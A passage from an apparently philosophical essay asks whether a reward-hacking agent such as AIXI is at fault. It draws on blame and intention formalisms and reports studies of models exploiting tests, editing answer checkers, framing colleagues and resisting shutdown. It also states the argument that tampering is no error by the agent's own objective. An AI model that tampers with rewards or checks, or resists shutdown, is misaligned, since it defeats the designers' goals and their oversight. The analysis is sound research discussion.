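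Permission to use exploits has not helped in every replication. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute told four models about the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to use them under most training settings. Wider misalignment was inconsistent, with average rates of 4.0 to 6.4 percent in the worst runs, although one model framed a colleague 27 percent of the time. A reader pointed out that the prompt asking for exploits had produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

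Permission can matter even when training involves no reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model that learned by imitating programs written to pass only the visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction encouraging such programs, the model was less likely to write them later without the instruction. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. Since this model never received a reward, reward maximization can't explain its behavior.

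The REINFORCE rule suggests how this could work, since each update raises the probability of an output given a particular prompt. If the prompt permits the exploit, the update makes the model more likely to exploit with permission, and may have less effect on what it does without permission. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports this kind of difference in two models that solved number puzzles and could alter the file that checked their answers. They altered the file in nearly every attempt when an instruction encouraged it during training, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. But the instruction also pointed out the loophole, so removing it took away a hint as well as the encouragement.

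### An instruction as input

The robot in the shower had only its reward as information about what its designers valued, whereas a language model whose prompt forbids an exploit receives its designers' standard, or at least a statement of it, in its input.

AIXI could receive the same sentence as an observation, but its decision rule would use it only to predict reward. In the earlier example of a lever that fixes the reward at 1, a prohibition would stop AIXI from pulling the lever only if it lowered the expected reward for doing so below the 0.6 for honest work, for instance by suggesting that somebody would catch AIXI. A request to use the exploit would likewise matter only as evidence about reward.

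A language model can comply without making that calculation, because its earlier training has made compliant text likely after an instruction. Reinforcement learning can then weaken that tendency if compliance consistently receives less reward. Under the five instructions, the models eventually used exploits much as an agent that knew the reward would, but the instruction still affected how soon they started and what they wrote about it.

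A standard doesn't become the model's objective just because the model receives it as input. Deciding whether the model intended to violate the standard, or is to blame for doing so, requires further criteria. If the prompt states the designers' wishes truthfully, it supplies a standard for the designer-relative shortfall. The same exploit then satisfies designers who asked for it and fails those who forbade it, like the trick Armstrong's AI played on the inspector and the tester. Armstrong's AI needed no information about which designers it had, whereas these models could find that information in the prompt.

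## What it takes to call the agent at fault

A language model that exploits a test after reading an instruction not to has at least received its designers' standard. AIXI has only its decision rule, and a short argument from that rule concludes that AIXI does nothing wrong when it seizes its reward channel:

- The agent's objective is expected observed reward.
- An agent errs only by failing its own objective.
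- Tampering maximizes observed reward.
- So an agent that tampers does not err, and the fault lies in the specification its designers wrote.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, come close to this view. They imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow (a common programming flaw) in the code that computes its reward and uses it to get an extremely high score. From the agent's point of view, they write, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

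*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, likewise says that reward hacking often means optimizing an objective "exactly as specified". One anecdote concerns a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface, but wins are so rare that developers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. The paper attributes the failure to the score and adds that the agents did not know their behavior was undesirable.

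The excuse in that last remark differs from the one in the argument. The NetHack agents did not know what people wanted, but under the argument AIXI would not be at fault even if it knew exactly what its designers wanted.

The premise about AIXI's objective is true by definition, but the same premise about a trained network would need evidence. The premise about tampering holds only where the agent can expect to keep control of the channel, and it fails for agents that would do worse by their own measure if they tampered. The premise about error isn't part of the formalism, because AIXI's equation doesn't define error. It is harmless as a definition of agent-relative error, but the conclusion is about fault, which is a broader notion.

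### Five claims about one lever

Calling the agent at fault could mean any of five things. The table applies each meaning to AIXI in the two-action example, where AIXI pulls a working lever that fixes its reward at 1 instead of doing a job worth 0.6. The harm is that the job doesn't get done.

| Claim | What decides it | True of AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| It erred by its own objective | Whether another action would have brought more observed reward | No |
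| It departed from its designers' objective | Whether another action would have been worth more to them | Yes, by 0.6 |
| It caused the harm | Whether the harm depended on what it did | Yes |
| It intended the tampering | Whether tampering was part of its reason for acting | Yes, in one sense |
| It is blameworthy | Foresight, alternatives and cost, and whether it is a fit subject for blame | Unsettled |

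The premise about error uses the first row to represent the whole table. The agent can be free of error in the first row's sense even when three of the other claims are true of it.

The definition of causation in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This fails when there is a backup. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The definition therefore allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. If neither Suzy nor Billy had thrown, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause. AIXI's case is simpler because the job would have got done if AIXI had worked. Even if a second agent had been waiting to pull the lever,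 AIXI would still be the cause. The test doesn't refer to what the agent was maximizing.

People also distinguish some of these claims in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the actor's state of mind, but also considered what the act caused when judging punishment.

### Putting a number on blame

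Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness as a matter of degree. Let $\varphi$ be the harm, $a$ the action the agent took and $a'$ an alternative. Write $P_a(\varphi)$ for the probability, judged beforehand, that doing $a$ results in the harm. Then

$$\delta_{a,a'}=\max\big(0,\;P_a(\varphi)-P_{a'}(\varphi)\big)$$

$$db_N(a,a')=\delta_{a,a'}\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

The first line measures how much more likely the harm is if the agent chooses $a$ rather than $a'$. The second reduces that figure if $a'$ has a higher expected cost $c$ to the agent than $a$. $N$ must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces the figure. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of $db_N$ over all the alternatives.

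The allowance for cost handles cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but people don't usually blame him for it.

To apply this to the lever, suppose that working earns 0.4 less than tampering because it uses energy. This difference is the cost of working, and pulling the lever has zero cost. The probabilities of harm are also assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

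| Chance of harm if it tampers | Chance of harm if it works | N = 0.5 | N = 0.8 | N = 4 | N very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the agent's degree of blameworthiness ranges from 0.16 to 0.80, although its action and the probability of harm stay the same. $N$ represents how much the person judging thinks cost should matter, and nothing about the agent determines it.

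In the bottom row, the harm is equally likely either way, as it might be if a second agent stood ready to pull the lever. AIXI would then cause the harm, but its degree of blameworthiness would be 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result reasonable in a case of their own, where a man poisons someone whom a third party would certainly have had killed anyway. They point out that such certainty is rare.

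Counting the 0.4 as a cost is questionable. They have in mind costs such as effort, danger and distress, and they acknowledge that the choice of what to count depends partly on whoever builds the model. If every forgone gain counted, a thief could plead that not stealing would have meant giving up the stolen goods. If the energy is not counted, the degree in the top row is 0.80 for every value of $N$.

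It also matters whose probabilities go into the formula. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use either person's own beliefs. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had. AIXI assigns probabilities only to its future observations and rewards, so it may assign no probability to a harm that would never show up in them. An engineer could supply the missing probability, but saying that AIXI *should* have had it assumes that AIXI had a duty to find out. The doctor has that duty because of his job, but it is hard to say how AIXI would have acquired one.

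The formula would also assign a degree of blameworthiness to a lawn sprinkler with two settings, if someone supplied the costs and the chances of a flood. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices, set aside the question of free will, and treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. An agent can also have a high degree of blameworthiness for one outcome of an act that is reasonable overall. In the trolley problem, most people find it reasonable for a bystander to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but the bystander is fully blameworthy, in the formal sense, for the one death. A figure of 0.80 for AIXI therefore measures how much its choice raised the chance of harm, and does not settle whether AIXI is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

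### What the agent means to bring about

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for it. In symbols, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ with

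$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set will do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ came out as they do under $\pi$. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to particular circumstances, so that the agent doesn't count as intending lucky results it had no influence on.

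For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends the payment. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend its destruction.

AIXI's utility is its observed reward, which makes the same test easy to run on the lever.

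| Guaranteed even if AIXI works | Reward for working | Reward for tampering | Does AIXI intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 1 | |
| The signal reads 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The lever is down | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The job stays undone | 0 at most | 1 | No |

AIXI intends the lever to be down as a means to the reading of 1, so in that sense it intends to tamper. Similarly, Ward and colleagues describe a robot that intends each step towards fetching coffee: getting the beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. But if "tampering" also means thwarting the designers, AIXI doesn't intend that part, because it would have no reason to go back to work if they were guaranteed to be disappointed whatever it did.

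The law sometimes uses a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects the agent is almost certain will follow. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. If AIXI is almost certain the job will go undone, it indirectly intends that outcome. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent.

Whether an agent intends an outcome can also depend on which variables the model has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends the man's death. Likewise, AIXI would intend the undone job in a model with a single variable for "signal fixed and job undone".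 Separate variables seem right where an agent could both fix the signal and do the job, as an AI model that grades its own answers can.

An agent can tamper with its reward function without intending to. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent without foresight has no such path through the rock parameter, so it doesn't intend the change to its reward function if it walks over the rock tile.

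Ward and colleagues propose a behavioral test for trained networks whose utility function nobody knows. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behavior. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin always at the far right of the level kept running right even after researchers put the coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not enough to explain what they did. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

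One could test an agent at the lever by fixing its signal at 1 in advance. A perfect reward maximizer would then earn 1 whether or not it pulled the lever, so the test would be informative only if the agent stopped pulling when it had nothing to gain. Ward and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that the behavioral definition agrees with the definition based on the agent's own utility.

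The test's results are also harder to interpret for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognize that the text was instructions for an explosive, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

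### When the agent knows its designers would object

AIXI could learn from its observations that its designers would disapprove of the lever, and use that knowledge to wait until they had left the room. The excuse offered for the NetHack agents would then not apply to AIXI. This kind of foresight makes a person's conduct worse. For example, a mechanic who knowingly sells a needless repair does something worse than one who honestly misdiagnoses the car.

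The mechanic's conduct is worse partly because the mechanic could have treated the customer's objection as a reason to stop. AIXI uses an objection only to predict reward. It is blameworthy if blame requires only foresight and a choice of actions, but if blame also requires an ability to respond to the objection itself, AIXI isn't blameworthy however well it predicts. The formal definitions contain no term for this ability, so they can't settle the disagreement. Language models given instructions are a harder case, because a change in the designers' stated wishes can change what the models do even when the reward stays the same.

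### Defective products

People also judge artefacts by what they were made to do. A clock that loses an hour a day is a bad clock, although it has no objective of its own. Amodei and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on evolution, that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. The radio satisfied the formal test, but it would be useless as a clock if somebody moved the computer.

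By this standard, a robot that tampers with its reward is defective, so the premise about error is false if "errs" includes being defective. This designer-relative judgment doesn't depend on any claim about what the agent maximizes. It also isn't blame, because people call the circuit defective without resenting it.

Finding the defective part is harder. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Suppose one company sold the learning program and another wrote the reward. The program does what its maker intended, even though the robot fails its owner.

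*AI Finds A Way* describes the usual repairs as changes to the reward or the training environment. In StarCraft II, for instance, agents rewarded for damaging enemies learned to let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage the enemies again. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found ways to break the simulator.

Designers can also fix tampering by changing the decision rule so that the agent no longer maximizes whatever signal arrives. The argument's conclusion that "the fault lies in the specification" is therefore too narrow if "specification" refers only to the reward function, because the decision to build a reward maximizer was also part of the specification.

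### Bonuses and implied terms

Employees who game a bonus scheme are also maximizing what their employer pays for, and people fault them anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives two examples from economics. Paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs fixing. Paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving.

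Both the mechanic and the teacher depart from what the employer wanted, but the mechanic seems much more clearly at fault. He has lied to customers, which breaks a rule that applied to him before the bonus existed. The teacher may have broken no rule, and economists suggest paying a fixed salary as the remedy. Blame in these cases seems to depend more on whether the agent broke a rule than on what the employer lost.

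Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain where such rules come from by comparing a robot that Amodei and colleagues describe with a human worker. The robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and will knock over a vase in its way. A worker whose contract specifies only payment per box walks around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she could lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase.

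Some of these sanctions would also work on AIXI, which would walk around the vase too if it expected a deduction for breaking it. But a worker who breaks the vase when nobody will find out has still violated an implied term, even if she never cared about vases. Defenders of AIXI have to explain why its indifference excuses it when hers does not excuse her. Their best answer is probably that she belongs to a community whose rules she understands and relies on when others owe her something, whereas the designers gave AIXI a signal to maximize and no part in such a community. That answer would be weaker for a system that took part in ordinary agreements with people.

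### Whether the agent has desires of its own

Economists study bonus schemes with principal–agent models, in which a principal, such as an employer, sets incentives for an agent who does the work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that artificial agents differ from employees. Employees have their own desires, so they may act against the employer's interests even when they know exactly what the employer wants. In AI, the researchers write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because designers who could state the correct reward function could program it into the agent.

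In the game they propose, the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, which only the human knows. In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.48$, so the human slightly prefers staples. On her own, she makes two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot starts out thinking every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and assumes that she simply makes what she likes best, it learns only that she prefers staples. It then makes 90 staples, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, she would have given up 0.04, but the robot would have known to make 50 of each.

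The robot falls 3.2 short by both its own objective and hers, since they are the same. It drew a reasonable conclusion from what it saw and had no conflicting desire. The loss came entirely from how she conveyed her preference.

AIXI doesn't fit this description well. Even if its designers knew the correct reward function and built a flawless device to compute it, AIXI would still have reason to take control of the wire that carries the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right about agents that can hold the designers' function as their own objective, but AIXI's rule has no term for that function.

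AIXI still differs from an employee who wants money, because its designers gave it the goal of maximizing reward. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the origin of this goal no longer matters for the agent's behavior once training has begun. Any difference between the stated reward and what people value then creates a conflict of interest between them and the agent, and the agent may act strategically.

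### Whether the designers are at fault

The designers aren't necessarily at fault just because the agent isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, working out more of them is expensive, and current methods can't reward some of what people value. Amodei and colleagues similarly look for general causes of bad objectives instead of treating them as just a sign of individual designers' incompetence.

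Designers can be excused for a reward flaw they couldn't avoid, but not for failing to prepare for one they could predict. A team that knows its reward function is probably flawed can't claim to be surprised when an agent finds the flaw, and it can still limit what the agent can reach. Suppose that enclosing the lever before deployment would have cut the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.3, at a cost of 2. With $N=10$, the team's degree of blameworthiness is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, even if nobody could have written a better reward.

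Dividing this figure among the members of the team is difficult. If each of ten engineers justifiably believes that the others will leave some other lever exposed, then none of them could have made much difference alone, and each one's degree of blame is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem for fishermen who together exhaust a fishing ground. They call the result "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest judging the group as a single agent first, but they leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

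### Harm without error

Making an agent more accurate can make it more dangerous to people whose objective it doesn't share. As long as AIXI underrates the lever, it keeps doing its job, at no loss to its designers. They lose everything once it corrects this error by learning that the lever works.

The harm can be much worse than an undone job. Amodei and colleagues are particularly worried about set-ups where a person provides the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or hurt that person. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent could intend such harm as a means. If it disables a guard to reach the button, and would have left the guard alone had the way been clear, it intends to disable the guard, even though it may have made no error by its own objective.

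In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought developers could often correct reward hacking in simple systems with little loss. A flawed ad placement system, for example, might lose some revenue until someone replaced it. They expected more serious problems from agents that act over long periods, since an agent that has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

Punishment would work poorly on such an agent. A penalty affects AIXI only by lowering its reward, and an agent that has fixed its signal at 1 no longer receives the penalty. The threat of a penalty might deter it beforehand, but only if it expected the penalty to arrive before it controlled the signal. An engineer deciding whether to leave the lever within reach needs to know how likely the agent is to pull it and how much people would lose, and neither depends on whether the agent would deserve blame.
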